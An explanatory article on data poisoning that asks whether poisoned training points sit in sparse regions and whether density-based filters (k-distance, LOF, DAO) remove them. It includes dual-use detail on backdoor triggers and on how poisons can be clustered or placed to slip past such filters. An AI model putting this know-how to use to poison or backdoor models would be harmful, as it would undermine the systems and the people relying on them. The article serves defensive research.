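# Do poisoned training points lie in sparse regions of the data, and does density-aware sampling remove them?

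## What the claim says and where it came from

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples, called poisons, so that the model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Opportunities are common because developers train models on web pages, uploaded files, emails and user feedback that nobody has fully checked. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists Microsoft's chatbot Tay among the real cases. Microsoft built Tay to learn language from its users, but it learned offensive statements.

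One defence against data poisoning is based on a guess that poisoned training examples lie in sparse regions of the data. If each example is represented as a point, with similar examples close together, most honest examples have many others nearby, while a poisoned one would have few. If that is right, a defender can drop the points in sparse regions, or draw them less often during training, without having to recognise any particular poison. Both methods are forms of density-aware sampling, which chooses training examples with a probability, or by a cut-off, that depends on an estimate of how much other data lies nearby.

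### What attackers want

The spam filter is the usual everyday example. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a popular filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In one version, the attacker used the most common words in Usenet discussion groups and controlled 1% of the training messages. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate email, which is enough to make most people switch it off. This attack is indiscriminate, meaning that its purpose is to raise the model's overall error.

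A targeted attack aims at one chosen input, without adding any special signal to it. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer could send the customer spam that mentions the rival firm, its products and its staff. The customer's spam filter would still work for other email, but it would classify the bid as spam. When Nelson and colleagues tried this attack on 20 randomly chosen emails, an attacker who could guess only 30% of the words in the target email changed the filter's classification for 60% of the targets.

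In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some of the training data so that the network learns to respond to it. Suppose that an office door opens for faces that a neural network recognises. An attacker gets photographs into the training set of various people wearing the same distinctive sunglasses, all labelled as the managing director. The trained network still recognises the staff correctly, but it also opens the door to anyone wearing those sunglasses. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first backdoor attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to training images. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning also cites later work that fooled face recognition with real sunglasses and earrings.

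*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) divides the field the same way, but *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) counts backdoors as a kind of targeted attack. Separating the two is useful when studying density, because the poisons in a backdoor attack usually share a trigger, while those in a targeted attack only need to affect how the model handles one input.

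An attack is clean-label if its poisons keep labels that look correct to a person. The dictionary emails fit this definition because they really are spam, but the photographs in the office-door example do not, because a person going through them would notice the false labels. NIST considers clean-label attacks the more realistic threat in some fields. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a malware-collection service, but anti-virus products assign its label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisons. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark that reran published attacks under common conditions, found that some attacks presented as clean-label produced examples that did not look natural and correctly labelled on inspection.

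Two numbers appear in nearly every experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. It ignores the length of each example, so it can make an attack look smaller than it is. At a rate of 2%, Nelson and colleagues' Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's chosen output. The bid-blocking attack succeeded 32% of the time with 100 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000 and half the target's words guessed. An indiscriminate attack has no chosen output, so researchers report the model's error on ordinary test data instead.

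### Where a training example lies

To call a region of the data sparse, we first have to choose a space in which to represent the points. The simplest choice is the space of raw inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Distance in this space is a crude measure of similarity, because shifting a photograph of a dog a few pixels to the left changes nearly every number even though the picture still shows the same dog.

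A trained neural network provides better coordinates for comparing examples. It passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and a final layer computes the answer from the last list. Cinà and colleagues write the early layers as a feature extractor φ and the final one as a classifier *f*, so the network's output for an input *x* is *f*(φ(*x*)). The numbers in φ(*x*) are the example's coordinates in feature space. Because the final layer has to separate the classes with a fairly simple boundary, training tends to bring examples of the same class together in feature space, and the shifted dog ends up near the original.

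Gradient space takes the label into account as well. A network contains a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. For each training example the learning algorithm computes how the error on that example would change if each parameter moved a little. The result is the gradient,

*g* = ∇<sub>θ</sub> ℓ(*f*(φ(*x*)), *y*),

where *y* is the label and ℓ measures the error. It has one entry per parameter, and training adjusts the parameters in the opposite direction. Two examples are neighbours in gradient space if they would change the model in the same way. Take two copies of one photograph, one labelled "dog" and the other "cat". They occupy the same point in feature space, and in gradient space they can be far apart.

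### The argument, premise by premise

The case for density-aware sampling as a defence against poisoning has five premises.

1. A poison that does harm must differ from clean data.
2. The difference puts it in a sparse region.
3. A defender can measure that sparsity.
4. Sampling by density then removes enough poison to stop the attack, at a tolerable cost in clean data.
5. An attacker who knows about the defence cannot move the poisons somewhere denser without losing the attack.

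Few people dispute that harmful points differ somehow from the rest of the data. NIST names this as the insight behind training-data sanitization, the general term for cleaning a dataset before training on it. But the difference need not be one of position. Nelson and colleagues caught their own dictionary emails by measuring their effect. They trained a small filter with and without each suspect message and rejected the message if accuracy fell by enough. This test caught every dictionary email and no innocent one, without using their positions in the data. It failed on the bid-blocking emails, whose harm shows up only when the bid arrives. The claim about sparse regions turns the general idea that harmful points differ into a method by specifying where to look for them. *Defending SVMs Against Poisoning Attacks*, from 2020, briefly says that one can regard poisoning samples as outliers,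 and derives from this the advice to remove the outliers before training or to train in a way that resists them.

Sceptics usually start with the problem of measuring density. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) complain that outlier filters suffer from arbitrary thresholds and from the curse of dimensionality. Data with many dimensions tends to be thinly spread everywhere, so a dataset of ordinary size gives a poor picture of where it is dense. A separate worry is that filters will remove clean data, because legitimate examples can be rare too, and a filter that uses only density cannot tell an unusual email from a malicious one.

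The last premise concerns adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. NIST describes a trade-off in backdoor attacks between success and detectability. This partly supports the premise, because it implies that an attack loses some success when it is made harder to detect, but the premise is true only if the loss is large enough to make the attack fail.

### Poisons as outliers, 2008 to 2018

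Many of the people who first worried about poisoning built intrusion detectors, so it was natural for them to think of poisons as outliers. An intrusion detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags whatever deviates from it. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) observed in *Antidote* that this gives an adversary a reason to tamper with the traffic the detector learns from. If attacks are by definition departures from the normal, it seems reasonable to look for them in the training data in the same way.

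In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues cut some 500 hours of traffic into slices of a few hours, trained a small model on each slice, had every model judge every packet, and removed the packets that too many models judged abnormal. Detection rates rose about fivefold on average. The method relies on each attack being confined to a short period, so that only a few models learn to accept it. The attack must therefore be sparse in time, but it can still consist of many near-identical packets arriving together. Cretu and colleagues say that their assumptions can fail while a worm is spreading, and do fail for attacks that persist through most of the training data. In 2011, *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* made the general claim that poisoning attacks are a kind of outlier, and defended against them by sampling outlying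 points less often.

Meanwhile the attacks became more mathematical. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, assumed an attacker who knows the training data and the learning algorithm and can therefore search for the poison that does the most damage to the trained model. Papers in this line of work call such attacks "optimal". Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, noticed that these attacks are optimized against the learning algorithm but not against any data cleaning done before training.

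For a linear classifier with features *x*, weights *w* and a constant *b*, they could explain why the search ends in empty space. Their learner minimises the squared error (*w*·*x* + *b* − *y*)², averaged over the training set. A poisoned point's term grows without limit as *w*·*x* grows, so the further out the point is, the more it can change the fit. In a two-dimensional illustration with 25 points per class, they let a single poisoned point move anywhere inside a square. The model's error on fresh data rose as the point moved away from the genuine data, and the point stopped at the edge of the square. Müller and colleagues later plotted a similar path for a neural network.

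Paudice and colleagues' defence starts with a small trusted dataset, checked by hand. They split it by class and, for each class, build an outlier detector that scores any new point. One score they use is the k-distance, which here is the distance from the point to the fifth-nearest trusted example of the class. They set a cut-off at a percentile of the trusted examples' own scores. A cut-off at the 99th percentile should keep about 99 in 100 genuine points. The filter scores each untrusted point against the class it is labelled as and discards it if the score is over the cut-off.

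They tried this with small training sets of 200 emails from Spambase, each described by which words it contains, and 800 pictures of handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST. The table gives the average test error for one of their less demanding detectors, which uses the distance to the nearest of 20 randomly drawn trusted points, with the cut-off at the 99th percentile.

| Attack | No poison, no filter | 20% poison, no filter | 20% poison, filter |
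|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, Spambase | 0.112 | 0.195 | 0.116 |
| Optimal, MNIST | 0.037 | 0.391 | 0.070 |
| Random label flips, Spambase | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.149 |

The filter undid over nine-tenths of the damage from the optimal attack on both datasets, although error on the digits remained nearly double its clean value. With the k-distance score, error on Spambase was 0.114 at every poisoning rate from zero to 20%, as one would expect if the filter removed every poisoned point each time. A more complex score, which compares a point's local density with that of its neighbours, did best on Spambase (0.111) but worst on the digits. Paudice and colleagues attribute the digits result to the difficulty of estimating density in 784 dimensions.

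In the bottom row, the attacker used the crudest attack in the paper, picking emails at random and changing their labels. Without the filter, this attack did less harm than the optimal one. But the filter undid less than half of that harm, so with the filter in place the crude attack did more damage. On average, the flipped emails lay closer than the optimal attack's points to genuine members of the class they were labeled as. Paudice and colleagues concluded that there is a trade-off between how much damage an attack does and how hard it is to detect, and that attacks should be designed with the filter in mind, but they did not test such an attack. They also warned that the filter depends on the trusted data, since an attacker who can contaminate that data can poison the filter too.

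### Isolated, clustered, embedded

"Outlier" covers more than one arrangement of points. A single email containing the English dictionary is isolated in an inbox, meaning it is far from all other points. A hundred such emails are clustered, because they are close to one another but just as far from honest mail. An ordinary newsletter that an attacker has relabelled as spam is embedded, because its text lies among that of other newsletters.

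These placements differ in two kinds of density. Clean density is how much unpoisoned data lies near a point, and observed density is how much data of any kind lies near it, including poisons. Both are low for isolated poisons and high for embedded ones. Clustered poisons have low clean density and, if there are enough of them, high observed density. A hand-checked sample like the one Paudice and colleagues assume helps a defender estimate clean density. Without one, the defender can directly estimate only observed density, because separating the two would require already knowing which points are poisoned.

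Whether a poison is isolated also depends on the space in which one looks at it. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes targeted poisons that lie inside a class or on its border in the network's feature space, but whose gradients are isolated early in training.

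## How density is measured, and why the answer depends on the choice

Besides choosing a space, a defender must decide whether to compare an example with the whole dataset or only with examples that share its label, whether to apply one standard of sparsity everywhere or judge each point relative to its surroundings, and whether to count other poisons as neighbours. Any of these decisions can change whether the same poison looks like an outlier or an ordinary point. Every density formula also has a setting for how far around a point to look, and with poisoned data that setting can matter more than the formula.

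### Scores for sparsity

The classical method in statistics is kernel density estimation. Place a small bump over every data point, then add up the heights of all the bumps at the location of interest. With bell-shaped bumps, *n* data points and *m* dimensions, Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel (2014), in *Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates*, give the density at a point *q* as

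density(*q*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>p</sub> (2π)<sup>−m/2</sup> *h*<sup>−m</sup> exp(−*d*(*q*, *p*)² / 2*h*²),

where the sum runs over all data points *p*, *d* is distance, and *h*, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps. Points within about one bandwidth of *q* contribute most of the total, and points several bandwidths away contribute almost nothing. An outlier is a point where the estimate is low.

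Many filters skip the bumps and use the k-distance, as Paudice and colleagues did with *k* = 5. Kernel estimation fixes a width and adds up what lies within it, whereas the k-distance fixes a number of neighbours and measures how far one has to go to find them. The volume of a ball in *m* dimensions grows as the *m*-th power of its radius, so the density around *q* is roughly proportional to

*k* / k-dist(*q*)<sup>m</sup>.

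A point's k-distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. A long k-distance means low density, and a point is an outlier if its k-distance exceeds a cut-off. This score is more than twenty years old, but *Randomized PCA Forest for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2025) lists it as one of the two most famous in its family of methods.

A single global distance cut-off works badly when some clusters are much tighter than others. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with 502 points: 400 in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and two outliers. One outlier is far from both clusters. The other lies just outside the tight cluster, at a distance smaller than the gaps between neighbours in the loose cluster. No single distance threshold can flag this second outlier without also flagging many members of the loose cluster. A forged bank notice could be in the same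 position, slightly apart from thousands of near-identical genuine notices but closer to them than one personal letter is to another.

Their answer was the local outlier factor, or LOF, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. The calculation has three steps. The reachability distance from *q* to a neighbour *o* is the ordinary distance between them, or the k-distance of *o* if that is larger, which smooths out chance differences among points that are very close together:

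reach(*q*, *o*) = max{k-dist(*o*), *d*(*q*, *o*)}.

The local density of *q*, written lrd(*q*), is one divided by the average reachability distance from *q* to its *k* nearest neighbours. Finally,

LOF(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>o</sub> lrd(*o*) / lrd(*q*),

with the sum running over those *k* neighbours. Deep inside a cluster the value is close to 1, however tight or loose the cluster is. A value well above 1 marks an outlier, because the point has emptier surroundings than its neighbours have.

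The simplified form, SLOF, leaves out the reachability distances and takes the mean ratio of a point's k-distance to those of its neighbours:

SLOF(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>o</sub> k-dist(*q*) / k-dist(*o*).

If a point has to reach three times as far as each of its neighbours to find *k* others, its SLOF is 3.

Schubert and colleagues showed that LOF and SLOF are closely related to kernel density estimation with an unusual kernel, whose height is the inverse of the distance, and they thought this choice had little theory behind it. They preferred to estimate density with a proper kernel first, and then measure how many standard deviations a point's density falls below the average among its neighbours. They also noted that the usual methods look for objects in sparse areas, but that theirs could be adapted to find unusual concentrations as well. This matters for poisoning because a filter that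 removes only points with high sparsity scores will leave a tight cluster of near-identical emails in the training set, even though the cluster is also an anomaly.

### Distances in many dimensions

A given difference in density changes the k-distance less as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the region around a poisoned point is ten times sparser than the region around a clean point. On a line, the poisoned point's k-distance is ten times as long. In ten dimensions it is about 1.26 times as long (the tenth root of ten), and in a hundred dimensions about 1.02 times.

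In a hundred dimensions, a tenfold difference in density changes the k-distance so little that any unrelated influence that shifts distances by a few per cent will outweigh it. Without such influences, and with the same dimension everywhere, a longer k-distance would still mean a lower density, so k-distance would rank points correctly. Distances between pairs of points also become more alike in high dimensions. A squared distance is a sum of one term per dimension, and a sum of many independent terms tends to stay close to its average, so the nearest points may be hardly nearer than the rest.

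How bad this gets depends less on how many numbers describe each point than on how many ways the data really vary. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, call the number of ways the data vary the intrinsic dimension, and note that it is often much smaller than the number of coordinates. Pictures of a handwritten 1 have 784 pixels each, but most of the differences between them come from slant, length and thickness. Intrinsic dimension also varies within a dataset. Around some points, doubling the radius of a ball doubles the number of data points inside it, as on a curve. Around others, it multiplies the number by about a thousand, as in ten dimensions. The local intrinsic dimension *L* is the exponent in this growth, so doubling a small radius multiplies the count by about 2<sup>L</sup>.

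The distances to a point's neighbours are enough to estimate it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, use

*L*(*q*) = −1 / [(1/*k*) Σ<sub>o</sub> log(*d*(*q*, *o*) / k-dist(*q*))].

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so most neighbours are almost as far away as the *k*-th one. The ratios inside the logarithm are then close to 1, so the logarithms are close to 0 and the estimate is large.

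Anderberg and colleagues put this exponent into SLOF and obtained the dimensionality-aware outlier score, DAO:

DAO(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>o</sub> (k-dist(*q*) / k-dist(*o*))<sup>L(o)</sup>.

The exponent converts a ratio of distances back into a ratio of densities. If a point's k-distance is twice that of every neighbour, its SLOF is 2 in any dimension. Its DAO is 2 if the neighbours lie along a curve, but 1,024 if the data around them are ten-dimensional, because doubling the distance is then much stronger evidence that the region is sparse. The two scores are equal when *L* = 1 everywhere, so SLOF is DAO with all data assumed to be locally one-dimensional. As with LOF, values above 1 suggest an outlier.

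To test the idea, Anderberg and colleagues generated 480 artificial datasets, each with two clusters of 800 points in a 32-dimensional space. One cluster varied in 8 dimensions, and the other in anywhere from 2 to 32. In each cluster, they labelled points as outliers if they lay beyond a distance that about 5% of the points should exceed. They measured how often an outlier scored higher than an ordinary point. When both clusters had dimension 8, DAO, LOF, SLOF and the plain k-distance did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew, the three older scores got worse. The k-distance declined most, losing almost one percentage point against DAO for every extra dimension of difference. A global cut-off on distance tends to flag points from the higher-dimensional cluster because distances there are longer. DAO also tended to do better on 393 real datasets, especially where intrinsic dimension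 varied most.

None of these outliers came from an attacker trying to damage a model. The experiments mainly show how false alarms arise: a defender who removes points with a large raw k-distance will lose clean data from the most varied parts of the dataset, whether or not the poisons are in those parts.

### Twenty poisons on a line

Even in one dimension, where none of these difficulties arise, a density filter can keep the poisons and remove clean points. For example, 1,000 clean points might lie one unit apart on a line, with an attacker adding 20 poisons spaced 0.01 apart, 100 units beyond the end.

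Clean density at the poisons is zero, since the nearest honest point is 100 units away. Observed density there is about 100 points per unit of length, compared with 1 per unit along the rest of the line. The premise that harmful points lie in sparse regions therefore holds here for clean density but not for observed density. Whether a filter responds to clean or observed density depends on *k*.

| Data examined | *k* | k-distance of a poison | k-distance of a clean point |
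|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,020 points | 5 | 0.03 | 3 |
| All 1,020 points | 50 | 130 | 25 |
| All 1,020 points | 100 | 180 | 50 |
| Random 5% of the points | 5 | about 200 | about 50 |

The values are for points away from the ends of their group. With *k* = 5, all the neighbours of a poisoned point are also poisoned, and it looks about 100 times denser than a clean point. A filter that dropped the sparsest points would remove clean points first. With *k* = 50, a poisoned point has only 19 poisoned neighbours, and the other 31 come from the line. Its k-distance is then about 130, which makes it the outlier. The change happens in a single step, as the k-distance of a poisoned point rises from at most 0.19 at *k* = 19 to about 100 at *k* = 20.

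More elaborate formulas have the same problem. With *k* = 5, the SLOF of a poison is close to 1, because its neighbours are as crowded as it is. At *k* = 50 it is about 2.8, which is enough to stand out. This is well below the fivefold gap in k-distance because 19 of the 50 neighbours in the average are poisons with similar k-distances. In kernel estimation, the bandwidth has the same role as *k*. The poisons appear eight times denser than the middle of the line with a bandwidth of 1, but four times sparser with a bandwidth of 100. *Randomized PCA Forest for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* also describes a score that counts how many other points have a given point among their *k* nearest, and treats points with low counts as outliers. With *k* = 5, the poisons are among one another's nearest neighbours, so this score does not identify them as outliers either.

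Random subsampling can avoid this problem with little compute. If the defender examines a random 5% of the data, about 50 clean points and one poison remain, so the poison has no other poisons near it. Its 5-distance is about 200, compared with an average of about 50 for a clean point (it would be 60 if the surviving points were evenly spaced). Subsampling leaves the ratio of the two densities unchanged but reduces the number of poisons relative to *k*. Looking at five neighbours in a twentieth of the data is much like looking at 100 neighbours in all of it, as the last two rows of the table show.

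About 36% of such samples contain no poison, so the defender has to split the whole dataset into batches, or draw many samples, to give every point a score. About 3 in 10,000 samples contain at least six poisons, which then hide one another at *k* = 5.

To catch a cluster, the defender therefore needs *k* to be at least the number of poisons in the sample examined; equality is enough because a poison is not its own neighbour. The defender can meet this condition by raising *k* or shrinking the sample. Huang and colleagues saw the same dependence in the features of a network trained on images and captions. When they raised the share of poisons in a batch, the poisons' k-distances fell sharply while those of clean examples stayed fairly stable.

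Breunig and colleagues had already found this problem in data with no attacker. One of their examples has groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The points in the group of 10 are strong outliers under LOF for *k* between 10 and 35, but those in the group of 35 become outliers only at *k* = 45. From *k* = 36 their neighbourhoods include points from the group of 10, and they reach the large cluster only when *k* equals the combined size of the two smaller groups. An attacker could hide poisons in the same way by placing two small groups near each other, so that *k* must exceed their combined size to expose them. Exact copies are also a problem, because a point with at least *k* duplicates has an average distance of zero to its neighbours and therefore an infinite LOF density. Breunig and colleagues suggested counting only neighbours at distinct positions, which handles exact copies but would not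 help with poisons 0.01 apart.

Increasing *k* to expose a larger cluster of poisons also exposes larger groups of rare but legitimate data. For example, 20 honest points in the same place, such as emails in a language that few users read, would get the same scores as the 20 poisons. Breunig and colleagues acknowledged that the choice of *k* depends on the application, since a user may regard 35 similar points either as a cluster or as outliers. They recommended computing LOF over a range of *k*, up to the size of the largest group that the user would still call outlying, and keeping each point's highest score. A defender would therefore have to guess how many poisons the attacker could insert.

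A defender with trusted data doesn't have to guess. If the defender measured distances only to a hand-checked copy of the 1,000 clean points, a poison's 5-distance would be about 104, compared with 3 for a clean point. It would stay at about 104 even if the attacker added a thousand more poisons in the same spot. Paudice and colleagues' filter measured distances this way.

### Dense overall, sparse within the class

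When the training data carry labels, the defender can compare each point only with others of its own class. This changes the measured density most for mislabelled examples. Suppose class A has 1,000 points at positions 0 to 999 on a line, class B has 1,000 points at positions 2,000 to 2,999, and an attacker relabels the A point at position 500 as B. Measured against all the data, the point's 5-distance is 3, the same as for any other point in the middle of a class, so it lies in a dense region. Measured within class B, its 5-distance is 1,504, because the fifth-nearest member of that class is at position 2,004, so it lies in an almost empty region.

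But within-class density can also miss poisoned points that form a group. Suppose the attacker relabels the 20 consecutive points from 490 to 509. Most of them now have a 5-distance of 3 within class B, the same as genuine members, because they are one another's neighbours. The defender again needs a *k* of at least 20 to tell them apart.

Measuring density within a single class also leaves fewer points, and poisons make up a larger share of them. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) ran most of its experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten equal classes. The attacker puts a trigger on pictures from various classes and labels them all as one target class. The usual poisoning rate was 0.2%, or 100 pictures, but because all 100 are added to a class of about 5,000, the rate within that class is close to 2%. A defender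 who wants *k* to exceed the number of poisons must then average over about 2% of the class, so the density estimate is hardly local.

The within-class comparison is less useful for two kinds of data. A clean-label poison resembles the class it belongs to, so there is no mismatch with its label to detect. Image-caption datasets have free text instead of class labels, so the defender must create classes first or do without the comparison.

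### Pixels, features and gradients

All these calculations depend on the positions of the points, which depend on the space the defender chooses. Poisoning some examples doesn't move the others in raw input space, but it can in feature space, because the network that computes the features has often been trained on the poisoned dataset. The poisons then help determine their own coordinates and those of every other point. Gradients have the same drawback, and they also change during training.

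To test whether pixels can be used in place of features, He et al. measured how far each CIFAR-10 image was from its class average, both in raw pixels and in the feature space of a network that had learned a backdoor. They found no obvious relationship between the two distances. Some images that were outliers in pixel space were very close to the centre of their class in feature space.

They then tried the raw distance as a filter. They removed every training picture more than 18 units from its class average in pixel space and trained a new network on the rest. The filter removed about 6,000 pictures, which was about 12% of the dataset and about 60 times the number of poisons in it. BadNets, an attack that uses a small patch as its trigger, still succeeded 90.7% of the time, down from 93.6% without the filter. Blend, which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture, still succeeded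 84.2% of the time, down from 86.5%.

This is good evidence against that filter, but weaker evidence about where the poisons were. Distance from a class average is a crude measure of density, because if a class consists of two separate groups, the average may fall in the empty gap between them. The attacker had also chosen pictures that an ordinary classifier could not easily distinguish from the target class, so the result may not hold for poisons picked at random. And the success rate is an insensitive measure of how many poisons a filter has removed. In another experiment, He and colleagues cut the number of poisons from 100 to 50, and BadNets still succeeded 91.8% of the time. The filter could therefore have removed half the poisons without changing the success rate much.

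## Why a backdoor attacker gains from sparse regions

An indiscriminate attack on a linear classifier moves its poisons into empty space because distant poisons distort the fit most, as Paudice and colleagues explained. A backdoor attacker doesn't want that distortion, because people inspect a system that starts making mistakes. In the office-door example, the attacker wants the staff to keep getting in as usual. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, derive a different reason for placing backdoor poisons in sparse regions. Their Density-aware Sample-specific Attack is a backdoor attack on image classifiers that deliberately places triggered images where clean data is scarce.

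### The mixture argument

The attacker selects a random fraction ρ of the training images, makes a small change to each, and labels them all as the target class. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of clean images at a point *x*, and *q*(*x*) the density of triggered ones. The victim then trains on a mixture with density

(1 − ρ) *p*(*x*) + ρ *q*(*x*).

Wang, Li and Wong assume that the victim's network is Bayes-optimal, which means that it gives each label exactly the probability that the label has at that point in the training distribution. Let *c*(*x*) be the probability of the target label at *x* in clean data. Since every triggered image carries the target label, the poisoned network gives that label the probability

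P(target | *x*) = [(1 − ρ) *p*(*x*) *c*(*x*) + ρ *q*(*x*)] / [(1 − ρ) *p*(*x*) + ρ *q*(*x*)].

One more symbol makes this easier to read. Let *s*(*x*) be the share of the training data at *x* that is poison:

*s*(*x*) = ρ *q*(*x*) / [(1 − ρ) *p*(*x*) + ρ *q*(*x*)].

The formula then becomes

P(target | *x*) = *c*(*x*) + (1 − *c*(*x*)) *s*(*x*).

Suppose the target class is "truck" and the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a cat. Clean data at the resulting point never has the label "truck", so *c* = 0. If 1% of the training set is poisoned and a clean image is as likely to fall at that point as a triggered one, the network gives "truck" a probability of 1%. If a clean image is a hundred times less likely to fall there than a triggered one, the probability is 50%. If it is a thousand times less likely, the probability is 91%. The table adds two other poisoning rates.

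| Clean density, relative to triggered density | 0.1% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| A tenth | 1% | 9% | 34% |
| A hundredth | 9% | 50% | 84% |
| A thousandth | 50% | 91% | 98% |

The attacker has two aims. One is to leave the network's behaviour on clean images alone, so the average rise in the target's probability on clean images should be small. The other is for triggered images to get the target label, so the average probability that they fail to get it should be small too. In the notation above, the two quantities are

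*L*<sub>1</sub> = average of (1 − *c*) *s* over clean images,

*L*<sub>2</sub> = average of (1 − *c*) (1 − *s*) over triggered images.

*L*<sub>1</sub> is small if few triggered images land where clean images are common, and *L*<sub>2</sub> is small if triggered images land where clean images are rare. Minimizing either loss therefore moves the triggered images away from the clean ones.

Wang, Li and Wong give the two aims separate weights, as if an attacker might have to trade one for the other. With exact densities there is nothing to trade. Writing out the two averages as integrals shows that

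*L*<sub>1</sub> = [ρ / (1 − ρ)] *L*<sub>2</sub>,

so any change that improves one improves the other in proportion. At 1% poisoning, *L*<sub>1</sub> is one ninety-ninth of *L*<sub>2</sub>. Since *L*<sub>2</sub> is a probability and cannot exceed 1, even a backdoor that never works raises the target's average probability on clean images by at most about one percentage point. Low clean density does serve both aims, but at small poisoning rates clean accuracy was never in much danger, and the real gain is in attack success.

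### Low clean density with poisoned neighbours

In this model, a backdoor works only where poisons make up a large part, and usually most, of the data around the triggered input. Wang, Li and Wong do not draw this consequence for density filters, but it follows from the formula by simple arithmetic. Where *c* = 0, the probability of the target label equals *s*, the share of local training data that is poison. So if the network classifies a triggered cat as a truck with probability 91%, about ten in every eleven training examples around that input are poisons.

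So the argument implies that poisoned points lie where clean data is sparse, but they need not be isolated. The observed density there also depends on how tightly the poisoned points are packed, which the formula doesn't specify.

For example, if the trigger moves every image by the same amount in the same direction, the triggered images form a shifted copy of the clean data. At 1% poisoning there are 99 clean images for each poison, so the middle of the copy is 99 times sparser than the middle of the original. In ten dimensions, its k-distances would be about 1.6 times as long, which a filter might detect. But if the trigger also makes the copy 37% narrower in every direction, its density rises 99-fold and matches that of the clean data. If the copy shrinks further, it becomes denser than the clean data, and the poisons look more ordinary to the filter than the clean images do.

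A defender with a hand-checked sample can avoid this problem by measuring distances only to clean points. But the defender may still detect very little because of the direction in which an effective trigger moves an image.

### The direction in which clean data runs out

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, concluded that a trigger of a given size works best when it points in the direction in which clean density falls fastest. They studied attacks that add the same change to every poisoned input. They counted an attack as successful if, as the training set grows, the poisoned model does about as well as a clean one, both on clean inputs and at giving triggered inputs the attacker's label.

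If each class of clean data follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the attacker's shortest step to a sparse region is in the direction in which the data vary least. The density falls to a hundredth of its peak about 3.0 standard deviations from the centre, and to a thousandth at about 3.7. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, reaching a thousandth takes a step of 37 in the first direction and 0.37 in the second. The trigger must also grow, though slowly, with the size *n* of the training set. A clean model trained on more data makes fewer errors, so the overlap between triggered and clean data has to shrink too. Wang, Kundu and colleagues prove that the squared length of the trigger must grow at least in proportion to ln *n*.

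Image data may not vary at all in some directions. For instance, a corner pixel could be black in every training picture. The density of clean data drops to zero as soon as a point moves in such a direction, so the theory implies that a trigger there will work however small it is. Wang, Kundu and colleagues use this to explain triggers that people cannot see.

One test of the theory used artificial data with two classes side by side in a plane, 100 training points and a poisoning rate of 20%. The classes differed along the horizontal axis and varied least along the vertical one. Vertical triggers gave the fewest errors on triggered inputs, and longer triggers did better than short ones. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch with a value of 15 on a scale of 0 to 255 gave an attack success rate of 87%, and a value of 30 gave 99%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 90% to 93%, which fits the idea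 that attack success and clean accuracy do not conflict. The CIFAR-10 experiment varied the trigger's strength but not its direction, so it supports the claim about direction only indirectly.

k-distance can fail to detect low density in thin directions. DSA may change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 such values, so the whole picture moves by at most 0.87 in a space where an all-black picture and an all-white one are 55 apart. A point's distance to its *k*-th nearest clean neighbour cannot change by more than the point itself has moved. The clean density at the new position can therefore be almost zero while the k-distance in pixel space barely changes. The poison would be in a sparse region by the mixture argument's definition, but a k-distance filter on pixels could still miss it. The same small change can move the picture much further in a network's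 feature space. Wang, Li and Wong motivate their attack in terms of where the poison lies in the learned features, but they train their density estimator on the images themselves.

### Spare capacity in the model

Empty space is useful to an attacker only if the model can learn a separate rule for it. Manoj and Blum made this condition precise in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021). They consider a family of models, such as all linear classifiers, and regions that have probability zero under clean data. The family's memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate regions of this kind that its models can label in any combination while still labelling clean data correctly. Manoj and Blum proved that, in their framework, a backdoor attack is possible exactly when this number is at least one, counting only regions that a permitted trigger can reach.

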